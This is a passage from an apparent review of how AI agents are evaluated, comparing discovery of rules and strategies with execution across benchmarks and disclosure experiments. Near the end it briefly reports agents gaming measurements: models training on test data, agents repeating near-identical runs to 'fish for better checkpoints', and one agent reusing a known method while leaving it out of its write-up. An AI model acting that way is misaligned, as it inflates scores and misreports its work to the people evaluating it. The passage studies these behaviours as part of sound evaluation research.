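| Campaign, 8 or more stages | 2 | 7 | 8 | 13 |
| Total | 32 | 57 | 71 | 79 |

*Instances solved, out of 14 per row and 84 in total.*

Flash went from 32 to 57 on the same tasks. Much of its difficulty in the first column came from limits on its reasoning, but someone who saw only that column might conclude that the model couldn't work out complicated systems or sustain an investigation. Across all its runs on this harder part, Flash reached the smaller token limit on 27% of its decisions. The reasoning setting and the token limit changed together, so their separate effects are unknown.

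The change raised the number of campaigns solved from 13 to 28, and the number of single questions solved from 19 to 29. The larger gain for campaigns is a hint that part of the apparent effect of length came from the limit. Lorup had also chosen the difficulty of these levels with Flash's results in mind, aiming for low scores at the top, which biases Flash's default scores downwards.

GPT-6.1 Sol nearly matched the scripted solver on added structure, with 37 solves to 38. It fell clearly behind only on the longest campaigns, with 8 solves to 13.

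### Raising the difficulty for a stronger model

Lorup then looked for levels that would still be hard for GPT-6.1 Sol. Each candidate level had to pass the admission rule before GPT-6.1 Sol tried 8 or 16 practice instances of it. Two families, group testing and inferring physical laws, allow a comparison of added structure with added length.

| Family | What changed | GPT-6.1 Sol | Scripted solver |
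|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden laws | Combined factors and an instrument that drifts | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Hidden laws | Campaign with 12 laws | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Hidden laws | Campaign with 16 laws | 0 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Group testing | One or two false test results | 29 of 32 | 31 of 32 |
| Group testing | Longer campaigns | 3 of 16 | 16 of 16 |

*Rows for added structure and for group-testing campaigns combine two or more levels.*

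The extra structure didn't hold GPT-6.1 Sol back because its methods could handle it. In the hidden-law family, it used Python to run the same kind of exhaustive search as the scripted solver, so more possible laws meant more work for the program, much as more functions had in CABRA. In group testing, it had no code tool, but it designed sets of overlapping tests that still worked if a result was false.

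The existing harder levels of the number-rule family, which are single questions, are an important exception. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 8, 7 and 4 of 16 on these levels, while the scripted solver solved 14 of 16 on each. This is one of the families where a fixed order of experiments fails, so added structure can still be hard when the agent has to choose its questions well.

Making levels longer didn't always make them hard either. Lorup built long campaigns for most of the other families and tested GPT-6.1 Sol on 21 such levels. The model solved at most 40% of instances on 13 of them, but more than 60% on 5. In the four-mechanism family, it solved 14 of 16 instances.

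These results suggest that GPT-6.1 Sol does better in families where the fixed-order policy also does better, though Lorup does not propose this pattern. GPT-6.1 Sol did well on long campaigns in the four-mechanism family, where running every experiment is nearly enough. It solved 11 of 16 in the heated-plate family, where the fixed-order policy works about half the time, and none of 32 in the number-rule and network families, where that policy rarely works. But it solved only 7 of 24 long campaigns in an industrial-control family, even though a fixed sweep of experiments works there 62% to 75% of the time. The pattern is tentative because there are so few families.

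### What made the long campaigns hard

The longest campaigns add stages and also let the agent see only its recent records, so it has to write anything else it will need in a notebook. In the new levels, the visible history covers about a stage and a half, the notebook is just large enough for a careful summary, and the experiment budget is exactly what the solver needs. A late question is about something the agent can no longer measure.

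Lorup ran a scripted version of the solver without a notebook on the campaigns of eight or more stages. It analyzed the visible evidence perfectly but still stayed below the 35% limit for shortcuts, which confirms that the notes matter.

GPT-6.1 Sol seems to have failed for the same reason. Lorup audited the model's failures on the first group of new levels. In all 32 failed campaigns, the model had used up its experiment budget, and in 29 it had left space in the notebook. It let facts disappear from view, then spent its budget measuring them again. A later audit of 123 failures on the other long campaigns found the same problem, including notes that mentioned a result but left out its value.

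Group testing shows why the number of stages and the loss of records need separate settings. In Lorup's main test, Flash solved 100% of three-stage campaigns, 96% of five-stage campaigns and 6% of eight-stage campaigns. Older records begin to disappear only in the eight-stage version, so the extra stages alone may have had little effect on the score. Running eight stages with the full history visible would separate the two effects.

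Mistakes also spread through a campaign, because an early one can make later answers wrong even when the agent reasons correctly from what it believes. Of the 203 five-stage campaigns in which Flash reached the last answer but failed, about half first went wrong in stage one or two. The success rate therefore doesn't simply follow p^n, which assumes independent errors.

### Why the two environments may disagree

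No experiment has tested the same agents in both environments, so any explanation of the disagreement is inference.

One likely reason is that the agents had different things to discover. Openhagen specifies which experiments the agent may run and what form the answer can take, so the agent can search the possibilities with a program or a careful plan, even when the hidden system is complicated. In MultiNet, the agent has to think of the possibility that a circle on the floor is a switch it can toggle by standing on it. Searching more possibilities doesn't help if the right one isn't among them. This could explain why an agent might handle far more hidden structure in a laboratory and still fail to work out a single switch in MultiNet.

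Length also had different effects in the mazes and the campaigns. A longer route through a maze mostly adds more walking, which the newer agents already do reliably, and the agent can see the whole maze in every picture. A longer campaign adds facts to remember and decisions about what to record, so by the test of what grows with n, its extra stages create new work.

The results labeled "discovery" and "length" may be more closely related than they appear, because both harnesses remove old information from the agent's memory. In the maze, an agent that forgets its failed attempts may keep trying the same wrong action. In a campaign, an agent that forgets an early measurement runs out of budget several stages later. The designer sees the first as a failure to discover and the second as a failure over a long task, though forgetting contributed to both.

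The models and inputs also differ, since MultiNet tested Astra and Opus 5.5 with pictures and Openhagen tested GPT-6.1 Sol and Flash with text. The most informative next step would be to run the same agents in both environments, with and without a full record of past actions. If the record helped in both, memory would account for part of each result. If it helped only in the campaigns, the switch result would look more like a true failure of discovery.

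## Experiments that give the agent the rules, the plan or the code

Other researchers have given an agent part of the strategy, kept the task the same and measured how much the score rose. The MultiNet switch still needs this kind of test.

In a disclosure experiment, the researcher decides which runs receive the rule, so the runs with and without it should otherwise be alike. Comparing successful runs with failed ones would not show whether the benchmark tests discovery or execution, because an agent that is good at finding rules may also be good at applying them.

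How to read a failure that remains depends on what the agent received. In the file-renaming task, the possibilities might look like this:

| The agent receives | Example | What it still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The rules | "Archive files start with the year in their first line" | Choose a method, then carry it out |
| A plan | The rule, plus advice to write a script that reads each first line | Write the script, test it and run it |
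| Code | The finished script | Run it |

### Rules without tactics

Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues (2026), in *DiG-bench*, gave the agent only the rules. Their benchmark has 70 text games in which the player must normally discover both the rules and the goal. Each screen is a short string of characters, and the player usually has fewer than ten possible actions. In one game, an object builds a bridge over a barrier, and the bridge is three times as long if the player stands on a particular symbol when activating the object. Many games have a sandbox where the player can experiment without using up a level's limited steps. At least one person beat each game on the first attempt.

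Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 of the 70 games without help. Battleday and colleagues then added a short description of each game's rules and winning conditions to the prompt, leaving out strategies, tactics and move sequences. With these descriptions, it won 69. In the remaining game, it completed seven of the eight levels with the rules and two without them.

In the model success = D × E, D is the chance of discovering the rules, and E covers both devising tactics and carrying them out. Dividing 18 by 69 gives a D of about 0.26. E was close to 1, so neither devising tactics nor carrying them out can have been much of an obstacle for Gemini.

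The counts are slightly inflated because a game counted as won if any of Gemini's runs won it. Most games had one run, but some had more, so the rule favours whichever condition had more extra runs. This might change the result for a few games, but it is unlikely to explain a difference of 51.

A bigger limitation is that only Gemini was tested with the rules. Claude Opus 5 won 50 games without them, so the rules could have added at most 20 more wins. A weaker model such as Qwen 3.6 27B, which won only one game, might not have been able to use them. The games are also short enough that most runs fit in a model's context window, so the result is weak evidence about execution on very long tasks.

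### Rules for picture puzzles

*Visual Cipher Bench* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) later included a control that DiG-bench lacked. It has 40 puzzles, each made up of one to three line drawings with no explanation of what to do. Agents had an hour per puzzle and could write and run Python. The best configuration, Astra at its highest reasoning setting, succeeded in 26.7% of its attempts.

Hong and colleagues wrote two hints for each of ten of the puzzles: a rule hint that stated the puzzle's mechanism, and a control hint that described how to represent the puzzle without giving the rule. In one puzzle, letters move around a ring of counters. The rule hint explained what happens in each round and when to stop. The control hint explained that only the letters move, not the counters, and that a circle marks the current position.

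GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna each tried every puzzle three times in each condition.

| Type of puzzle | Attempts | No hint | Control hint | Rule hint | Both hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule induction | 27 | 0 | 1 | 23 | 24 |
| Logic and planning | 27 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Spatial | 18 | 7 | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Outside knowledge | 18 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| All | 90 | 11 | 15 | 46 | 52 |

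*Attempts solved, three models combined.*

The control hint added 4 solved attempts and the rule hint added 35, so most of the gain came from the rule itself. The number of attempts that ran out of time also fell from 51 to 29 with the rule hint.

Hong and colleagues conclude that the main weakness of current agents is discovering rules, not carrying out long plans. Astra's results fit that conclusion. It solved 7 of 30 attempts without a hint and 21 when given the rule, so its D is about 0.33 (7/21) and its E is 0.7 (21/30). GPT-6.1 Sol improved from 4 to 20. But GPT-6 Luna solved only 5 attempts even with the rule, so discovery was not its only problem.

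The differences between puzzle types partly reflect how much the hints revealed. In the rule-induction puzzles, the hidden rule is the procedure, so an agent that receives it knows nearly every step. In two of the three logic puzzles, the hints explain how hidden numbers change, but the agent still has to work out the starting numbers, which can take a large search. An agent that fails here may lack an efficient search method, and it would be misleading to call that a failure of execution.

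### A complete plan

Sinha and colleagues gave the model both the plan and the knowledge it needed. The knowledge was a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99, and the plan was the word to look up on each turn. The model looked up the word's number and added it to a running total. If "apple" is 12 and "river" is −5, the total goes from 0 to 12 and then to 7. The number of turns therefore changes only how much the model has to execute.

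Seven models of different sizes from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost always right on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting every total right through turn 15. If its accuracy had been constant, it would have been at most about 95.5% per turn. Since the model started out nearly perfect, its accuracy must have fallen.

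Larger models lasted longer, even though the smaller ones had all the knowledge the task required. This suggests that larger models have advantages besides knowing more or planning better.

To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the answers were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. An answer counted as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so old mistakes did not automatically cause new ones.

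Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even when the record contained no errors, which suggests that the length of the record was part of the problem. Accuracy fell further when the record contained more errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 with a correct record, but they too were less accurate when it contained errors. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. They suggest that it occurs because models learn to produce likely continuations of a text, and a record full of errors is likely to continue with more.

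The Qwen3 models did not show this effect when they reasoned before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers. Deleting old turns also reduced the effect in models that did not reason. The accuracy per step, p, can therefore depend on both the model and what the harness keeps in the record.

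Reasoning also let models add far more numbers in a single answer. Without it, even very large models could not reliably add more than six. With it, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could add 120. These scores date from September 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. The models also worked without tools, so the scores don't apply to an agent that can write a script.

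Early mistakes also matter in more realistic work. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) classified 6,967 mistakes from failed runs on software engineering and computer-use tasks. Agents rarely caught and corrected their first mistake, and it often carried through to the end. In about 43% of the failed runs, however, the failure built up gradually, with no single turning point. Carrying a mistake forward differs from self-conditioning, because a wrong edit early in a project can spoil later work that depends on it even if the agent is no more likely to make fresh mistakes.

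### Help with one ability at a time

An agent with a complete plan may still lose track of where it is. Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues (2026), in *LUMINA*, separated planning from keeping track in three small game worlds. In ListWorld, the agent deletes items from a list by their position, working from left to right, until it matches a target list. In TreeWorld, it searches a branching structure for a value. In GridWorld, it crosses a grid while avoiding holes. A program can work out the best move in each world, so it can also give accurate help at every turn:

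- Planning help describes a small job for the current turn that requires no thinking ahead.
- State help tells the agent where things stand, such as its position on the grid.
- History pruning deletes the record of earlier turns, leaving the state help in its place.

Each kind of help usually raised the success rate, but the most useful kind depended on the world. State help was the most useful in TreeWorld. In GridWorld, planning help raised the success rate, while history pruning lowered it. History pruning was the most useful in ListWorld, where each deletion shifts the positions of the later items. An agent can therefore know which item to delete and still give the wrong position, which may be why planning help did little for the Gemma 3 models in that world.

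The results also depended on model size. Rakhsha and colleagues gave larger Qwen3 models harder versions of the tasks so that all the models started from similar success rates. Planning help was about equally useful at every size. State help was more useful to the larger models. History pruning helped the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters but hurt those with 14 and 32 billion. The effect of disclosure measured on one model may therefore not hold even for a larger model from the same family.

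Rakhsha and colleagues also measured how often an agent's individual moves were optimal. More than 60% were, even on tasks so long that agents almost never finished them. Errors compound here as they do when an agent renames files by hand, and in ListWorld one wrong deletion is enough to fail the task.

These models were fairly small and wrote brief reasoning instead of using their full reasoning mode. The main comparison also averages over task lengths, so it can't show whether help matters more on longer tasks.

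*Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026) tested GLM-5.3-Flash in a harness that stored hidden rules it had already verified and tracked the current state. With both features, the agent completed 75% of tasks without breaking any policies. Removing the stored rules reduced this to 40%, and removing state tracking reduced it to 65%. The rules mattered more in this case, but every score is a multiple of 5%, which suggests that there were only about 20 tasks.

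### Advice compared with working code

An agent that is told the strategy may still fail if it can't build what the strategy requires. In the unfamiliar-language tests, the strongest agents wrote programs to generate Brainfuck and Befunge-98 code. Sharma and colleagues tried to pass this strategy on to three weaker agents.

In one condition, the prompt advised the agents to write a generator, build reusable parts, test them locally, and regenerate faulty code instead of patching it. In another, the agents received this advice, a Befunge-98 simulator, and working code for common jobs such as managing memory cells, doing decimal arithmetic and printing numbers. None of this code solved a benchmark problem.

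| Agent | Brainfuck: no help | Advice | Advice and code | Befunge-98: no help | Advice | Advice and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 | 64 | 66 | 78 |

*Problems solved, out of 80 in each language.*

Advice never added more than four solved problems. The code added 48 for GPT-5.4 mini and 52 for Sonnet on Brainfuck, where Sonnet matched Claude Opus 4.6. Sharma and colleagues conclude that these two agents mainly lacked the ability to build the reusable parts, not the idea of using them.

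The estimate of D depends on which of these conditions counts as disclosing the strategy. For Sonnet on Brainfuck, dividing the unaided score by the score with advice gives 12/12 = 1, which suggests Sonnet had no trouble with discovery. Dividing by the score with code gives 12/64 = 0.19, which suggests discovery was its main problem. The same helper code works for all 80 problems, so it belongs to the strategy by the test of what grows with the task. But the code is also finished and debugged, so supplying it removes some chances to make mistakes.

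Haiku's scores barely changed even when it had the code. It seems Haiku couldn't combine the parts into working programs. If Sharma and colleagues had tested only Haiku, they might have concluded that access to the strategy makes no difference.

### Information, time and model size

Researchers can also compare disclosure with other ways of helping an agent. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, did this with tasks such as estimating the redshift of galaxies, a measure related to their distance, from images. The agent's sandbox contained published specialist models, and the agent had to find the right one and write code to run it. It received one of four levels of information:

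- nothing beyond the task description;
- the name of the relevant specialist model;
- the name and instructions for loading and calling the model;
- all of this plus a complete recipe for the task.

Wiedmann and colleagues also varied the time limit, the size of the agent's own model, how it used reasoning, and how strongly the prompt asked it to check its answer. They ran every combination five times on each of four tasks. Follow-up experiments brought the total to 18,240 runs.

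Information had the largest effect in all three tasks where the specialist outperformed the agent's own model. Wiedmann and colleagues measured each setting's effect as the difference between the best and worst average scores across its levels, divided by the typical spread between repeated runs. The effect was 1.45 to 1.93 for information, 0.17 to 1.25 for model size and 0.14 to 0.26 for time. Agents with more information also finished sooner and cost less.

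As in the maze experiment, the ranking depends partly on how widely each setting was varied. Information ranged from nothing to a complete recipe, but the time limit only rose from 5 to 20 minutes. Information might have ranked lower if the most informative level had given only the specialist's name.

The ranking also came from Qwen3.5 models. Information ranked first for Step-3.7-Flash, another open-weight model, but the time limit mattered most for Claude Sonnet 5. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, gives further evidence that time matters for leading models. It tested six models with limits from 1/128 to 1/2 of the normal time and compared the results with full-length runs. Each doubling of the time added about 5 points for the GPT models. For the Claude models, the gain from a doubling grew from about 2 points at the shortest limits to about 10 at the longest.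 This experiment did not vary the information, so it can't show whether information or time matters more.

In the study by Wiedmann and colleagues, the effect of extra time also depended on how much information agents had. When they had little, extra time helped more of them finish but did not raise the average score of those that did. When they knew how to call the specialist model, more of them finished and their average score rose. The effect differed by model size too, with extra time raising the average score for the largest Qwen model but lowering it for the two smaller ones. Wiedmann and colleagues suggest that an agent without a productive approach uses the extra time to continue with a poor one until it has something to submit.

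The repeated runs were necessary because 42% of the configurations finished in some runs but not in others. A disclosure experiment with one run per task can detect a jump as large as Gemini's from 18 games to 69, but it could easily miss a small effect or find one that isn't there.

### When a hint shortens the work

Giving an agent the rules can also make the rest of the task easier, because the agent doesn't have to run experiments to find them. In DiG-bench, Gemini almost stopped using the sandbox when its prompt included the rules. Battleday and colleagues noticed informally that Gemini seemed to get worse as its record of the game grew, so the rules may have improved its play partly by keeping that record short. Four of Gemini's runs also stopped at a spending limit and counted as losses, and an agent that doesn't need to experiment is less likely to reach the limit.

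Dividing the unaided score by the score with the rule disclosed can make discovery look harder than it is. Suppose an agent finds the naming rule in half of its trials, so D = 0.5. When the designer supplies the rule, the agent renames every file correctly 90% of the time. When it finds the rule itself, it has less of its budget left and succeeds only 72% of the time. Its unaided score is therefore 0.5 × 0.72 = 0.36, and the ratio is 0.36 / 0.90 = 0.40, which is lower than the true D of 0.5.

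To test whether discovery hurts later execution, evaluators can let an unaided agent work until it states the correct rule, then give that rule to a fresh copy with only the remaining budget. If the fresh copy does much better than the original agent does from that point, the long record was hurting execution. If it does worse than a copy given the rule and the full budget, losing time or tokens to discovery hurt execution.

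### When agents ignore the help

A hint can also fail because the agent doesn't use it. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) placed complete solutions where agents were likely to find them. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the three models tested came across the solution in 79% to 81% of runs but opened or ran it in only 37% to 50%.

The gap was larger on AppWorld, where agents manage things like email and calendars through simulated apps. The built-in help text listed a command that returned the full solution. One model, gpt-oss-120b, saw this text in 97.5% of runs and used the command in 0.5%. Its score was 40.5% without the planted solution and 43.1% with it. Because the agent hardly ever looked at the solution, a designer who treated planting it as disclosure would calculate a D of 0.94 and wrongly conclude that the agent nearly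 always knew what to do.

Agents that reasoned more were more likely to use a solution they found. On Terminal-Bench, the share of gpt-oss-120b's runs that used a solution after seeing it rose from 18% at the lowest reasoning setting to 46% at the highest. On SWE-bench Verified, agents with a dedicated file editor were less likely to use the solution than those with only a command line, although the editor improved their overall scores. Engländer and colleagues suspect that agents with an editor start editing out of habit without looking around first.

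Planted files are a harsh test of disclosure because the agents weren't told to use them, and an agent might reasonably avoid a file labelled as the solution because using it looks like cheating. A rule in the prompt is much harder to overlook, but agents don't always follow it. In *TellOnce* (2026), coding agents received rules learned from earlier corrections. With the relevant rules given as text, the three models had violation rates of 49.8% to 84.7% on one benchmark. A system that checked their work and stepped in when they broke a rule reduced these rates by 15 to 16 percentage points.

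If the score doesn't rise after disclosure, the designer needs to check whether the agent tried the strategy. In the file task, the log would show whether its first few new names followed the rule. If they did and later ones didn't, the problem was probably execution. If none did, the agent may have ignored or misunderstood the hint, and the experiment hasn't yet measured how well it executes the rule.

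### What a control hint adds

Even an agent that uses a hint may benefit from something other than the strategy in it. The extra text can draw attention to part of the task, clarify the answer format or prompt more careful work. A matched control hint appears in the same place, is about as long and detailed, and gives true information about the same task, but leaves out the strategy.

*Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) compared a general reminder with a more specific hint. Six models continued from the same 116 points in a set of tasks, with and without a reminder to think about how the task's requirements depend on one another. The reminder alone changed success rates by between −2.8 and +5.2 percentage points. Adding an example in which a mug had to be heated before it went on the table helped some models more than the reminder alone did, but it didn't help all of them. One Qwen version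 improved from 41.7% to 58.3%, while the strongest model fell from 89.7% to 85.3%.

The control hints in Hong and colleagues' puzzles are better matched to the rule hints, because each describes the same puzzle as its rule hint, but the rule hints are usually longer. In the puzzle with the ring of counters, the rule hint has 49 words and the control hint has 26. The olympiad study instead used sketches for the wrong problem, which controls for the length and style of a hint but could also mislead the model.

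For the file task, a control hint might explain that the grader checks every name, including the part after the dot, and that the archived files contain plain text. Suppose the agent scores 0.36 with no hint, 0.45 with the control hint and 0.90 with the rule hint. The rule hint probably has some of the same side benefits as the control, so the fairer comparison is 0.45 / 0.90, which gives a D of 0.50. Using the score with no hint would give 0.40 and overstate how much not knowing the rule lowers the score. The control can't correct for the work the rule saves, because an agent with the control hint still has to search for the rule.

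A control matters most when the gain is small. Gemini's improvement from 18 games to 69 is too large for any plausible control to explain. But in the logic puzzles, the control hint raised the number of solved attempts from 1 to 4 out of 27, and the rule hint raised it to 6. Without the control, Hong and colleagues could have attributed all five extra solutions to the rule, even though a description of the puzzle alone added three.

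## Agents observed on open-ended research tasks

The disclosure experiments were possible because the designers knew what the agent was missing and could supply it. In open-ended research, nobody knows the answer in advance. An agent that has to train a better model can choose from many methods, most of which help to some extent. Each strategy has a ceiling, the best score anyone could reach with it, and isn't simply right or wrong.

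### Agents that train other models

*What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied the distinction to 1,338 recorded runs on PostTrainBench. The benchmark gives an agent ten hours on one GPU to post-train a "base" language model, which means training a model that only continues text to do well on a target test.

They define a strategy by three choices:

- the training algorithm, such as supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers, or reinforcement learning (RL), in which it tries out answers and receives a reward for good ones;
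- the source of the data, such as curated examples or ones the agent generates itself;
- the stages of training, such as SFT alone or SFT followed by RL.

If two successive training runs differ in any of these, the agent has changed its strategy. If they differ only in things like the learning rate, the data format or a bug fix, it has changed its execution.

Only 74 of 3,557 successive pairs (2.1%) were strategy changes. Most runs contain just a few pairs, so the share of runs with a change could be higher, but it is at most 8.2% (74 of the 900 runs that trained anything). First choices depended more on the agent than on the task. Codex CLI started with parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which updates only a small set of parameters, in 89.5% of cases, while Claude Code started by training all the parameters in 71.9%.

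Lim and colleagues call the agents reliable executors because their average score beat the base model's on every benchmark. That label seems generous, since 438 of the 1,338 runs contain no confirmed training. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) also reports execution problems. Three of its four attempts to have agents produce a machine-learning paper failed during implementation or evaluation.

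### Splitting the gap to the best score

Let V be the best score in a run, V\* the best score achievable with any strategy, and V\*(s₁) the best achievable with the run's first strategy, s₁. If the agent never changes strategy, then

V\* − V = [V\* − V\*(s₁)] + [V\*(s₁) − V]

The first bracket is the strategy gap and the second is the execution gap. Suppose the best achievable score is 80, the first strategy could reach 60, and the agent scored 50. The strategy gap is then 20 points and the execution gap is 10, for a total of 30. The two gaps are added, whereas D and E(n) are multiplied, because research tasks give partial credit and even a poor strategy earns some points.

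The formula is correct by definition, but nobody can observe V\* or V\*(s₁), because each is a maximum over every possible configuration and an agent in this benchmark tries about four. Lim and colleagues use the official version of the model, which its developers post-trained, as a reference point in their controlled experiments. That version doesn't give V\* either, because an agent may be unable to match it within ten hours, a limit the developers didn't have, and an agent that trains for one test could in principle beat it.

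In those experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code post-trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base three times for each condition and test. In one condition, the agent also had a journal of its experiments, a library of training recipes and known pitfalls, and a second agent that diagnosed its results.

| | GSM8K | HumanEval | Average with AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.84 | 5.48 | 5.44 |
| Opus 4.6 alone | 64.70 | 32.00 | 33.34 |
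| Opus 4.6 with journal, library and evaluator | 77.30 | 62.80 | 48.55 |
| Official model | 88.70 | 66.46 | 62.83 |

*Scores in per cent. GSM8K has school mathematics problems, HumanEval has short programming problems, and AIME 2025 has competition mathematics problems.*

With this help, the agent closed 75.1% of the gap between the base model and the official one, up from 48.6%, but it kept its usual strategy. On HumanEval, it trained 14 SFT variants in a row and wrote an RL script that it never ran. Across the experiments, it adopted all 22 of the evaluator's suggestions about execution and none of the 21 about strategy.

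These scores put a lower limit on the execution gap. On HumanEval, Opus alone scored 34.5 points below the official model, and better execution of the same kind of strategy recovered 30.8 of those points. The strategy gap would be less than 4 points if the official score were the best achievable, but it could be as large as 27 if the best achievable score were 90. So the finding that agents rarely change strategy doesn't by itself show that strategy limits their scores.

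AIME fits the strategy explanation better. Scores there stayed close to zero whatever the agent adjusted, while the official model reached 33.33.

### More compute and human redirection

Lim and colleagues also tracked how scores rose as the agent used more tokens. On GSM8K, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the token budget, and the last 11 million tokens added only 2.1 points. On HumanEval, the first half added 51.8 points and the second added 9.8. On AIME, about 14 million extra tokens yielded one more correct answer, which could be chance. Scores would flatten like this near a strategy's ceiling, but also if the agent had stopped finding good ways to adjust the strategy.

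Human advice before training changed which strategy the agent chose, but the agent still tended to stick with it. On AIME, the reviewer asked it to spend most of its budget on RL. The agent did so and even dropped a preliminary SFT stage after finding that the base model didn't need one. The runs reached their best scores early, and the agent spent the rest of the time on adjustments that didn't help.

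Redirecting the agent in the middle of a run worked better. In each of three tests, Lim and colleagues restarted a finished run from a saved point, told the agent to switch to a specific alternative, and gave it the same remaining time as the original run. The redirected run beat the original in all three, by as much as 17.44 points on GSM8K. When they instead asked the agent to reconsider its strategy without naming an alternative, it chose to continue with its current strategy every time.

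The second instruction works much like a control hint, and it shows that a reminder was not enough. Lim and colleagues conclude that the agent fails to decide to reopen its strategy. But the successful instruction told the agent both to switch and what to switch to, and the researchers who chose the alternative already knew how the original run had ended. Each comparison also rests on a single pair of runs. Separate runs by Opus on GSM8K had a standard deviation of 9.6 points, so a difference of 17 points between two of them would not be very unusual, although runs that share their first half should vary less.

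Lim and colleagues used Opus 4.6 because Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 gave more variable results or trained on test data. Some of that variability could have come from trying different strategies. If so, using Opus 4.6 would make agents look less likely to vary their strategies than the newer models are.

### Who decides what a strategy is?

In the file-renaming task, the designer can separate strategy from execution by asking which part of the work grows with the number of files. There is no such test when the task is to train a model, so the labels depend on the analyst's list of strategies. Lim and colleagues labelled the runs with scripts and a language model, then reviewed the labels by hand.

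Their list treats full and parameter-efficient fine-tuning as different strategies. Another analyst might call that choice a setting within SFT, which would remove much of the contrast between Claude Code and Codex CLI. Counting every new selection of training examples as a new strategy would give far more than 74 changes.

Even with agreed labels, comparing runs that changed strategy with runs that didn't would be misleading. Claude Code changed strategy in about 11% of pairs on AIME, where it was failing, and never on BFCL, a test of using software tools. Runs with a change would therefore score lower on average, even if changing strategy always helped. CABRA's study of SWE-bench logs had the same problem, since struggling agents may read more code. Forking a run from a saved point avoids this problem, because both branches have the same task and history.

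### Reinventing a method that people had already found

Because the best possible score was unknown, Epoch AI, a research group, used a human discovery as the reference. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test, InnovationEval, in which an agent had to invent a post-training technique that beat a strong existing baseline. Epoch then compared the agent's gain over the baseline with that of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. If the baseline scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, an agent's technique that scored 51.5 would have achieved 15% of SDPO's gain.

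GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Sol reached 15% of SDPO's gain, or 35% before adjusting for how much its technique slowed training. Sol seems to have copied earlier methods that it had access to. Fable 5's technique did not improve on the baseline.

Both agents also repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the luckiest results. Fable 5 described its own repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Epoch excluded the gains from these repeats. Such repetition can inflate any measure that takes the best score in a run, including V in the gap formula. If results vary by chance, an agent that repeats the same experiment ten times will usually get a higher maximum than one that runs it once, even if its strategy and execution are no better.

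An agent can score low on InnovationEval because it lacked a good idea or because it had one and failed to make it work, and the score alone doesn't show which. Results from newer models happen to give some evidence about this, because their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory. It searched the starting code for the name "SDPO" but didn't mention the method in its write-up. When a model can recall the method, its score depends on how well it recalls and implements it rather than on discovering it, so Astra's higher score isn't evidence that it is better at inventing techniques.

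The newer models still fell short of the original SDPO result. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch gave it the text of the paper, which amounts to a disclosure experiment. The Fable 5 result is more informative because the original test used the same model. Fable 5 would not have matched SDPO even if it had thought of the idea, so its failure to discover the idea explains at most part of its shortfall.

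Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments went badly. In Lim and colleagues' terms, this would count as revising a strategy in response to evidence. But SDPO was known to work, so the problem must have been in the implementation or in noisy results. Frequent changes of strategy are therefore not a good sign in themselves.

Tests like this also go out of date quickly. Epoch plans to repeat the method, which will presumably require a new paper once models have learned the old one. Some papers' ideas are easier to discover than others, so a higher score on the new paper could reflect either a better agent or an easier discovery.

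Prime Intellect, an AI company, also compared agents with a human record, in a contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The baseline took 3,290 steps and the record was 2,600, so an agent that needed 2,945 would have closed half the gap. Fable 5 and Opus 5 did far better than the other models, but no run produced a fundamentally new method, and the techniques that worked all resembled published ones. An agent can evidently improve a research score by choosing and combining known techniques well, and it is again up to the analyst whether to call that strategy discovery.

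### Variation between runs

When the right strategy is unknown, differences between repeated runs may offer a clue. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) ran the same agent eight times on one programming problem. The runs' best scores levelled off between 68.3 and 100, and the gaps remained after much more computing.

To see whether the runs had settled on different approaches, Cai and colleagues had a language model judge which of two solutions was more like a third. They used these judgments to draw a map in which similar solutions lie close together. Solutions from one run tended to stay in one region, which they call an idea basin. The map correctly predicted 85% of the judgments held back for checking, so it captures what the language model considered similar, though a human expert might have grouped the solutions differently.

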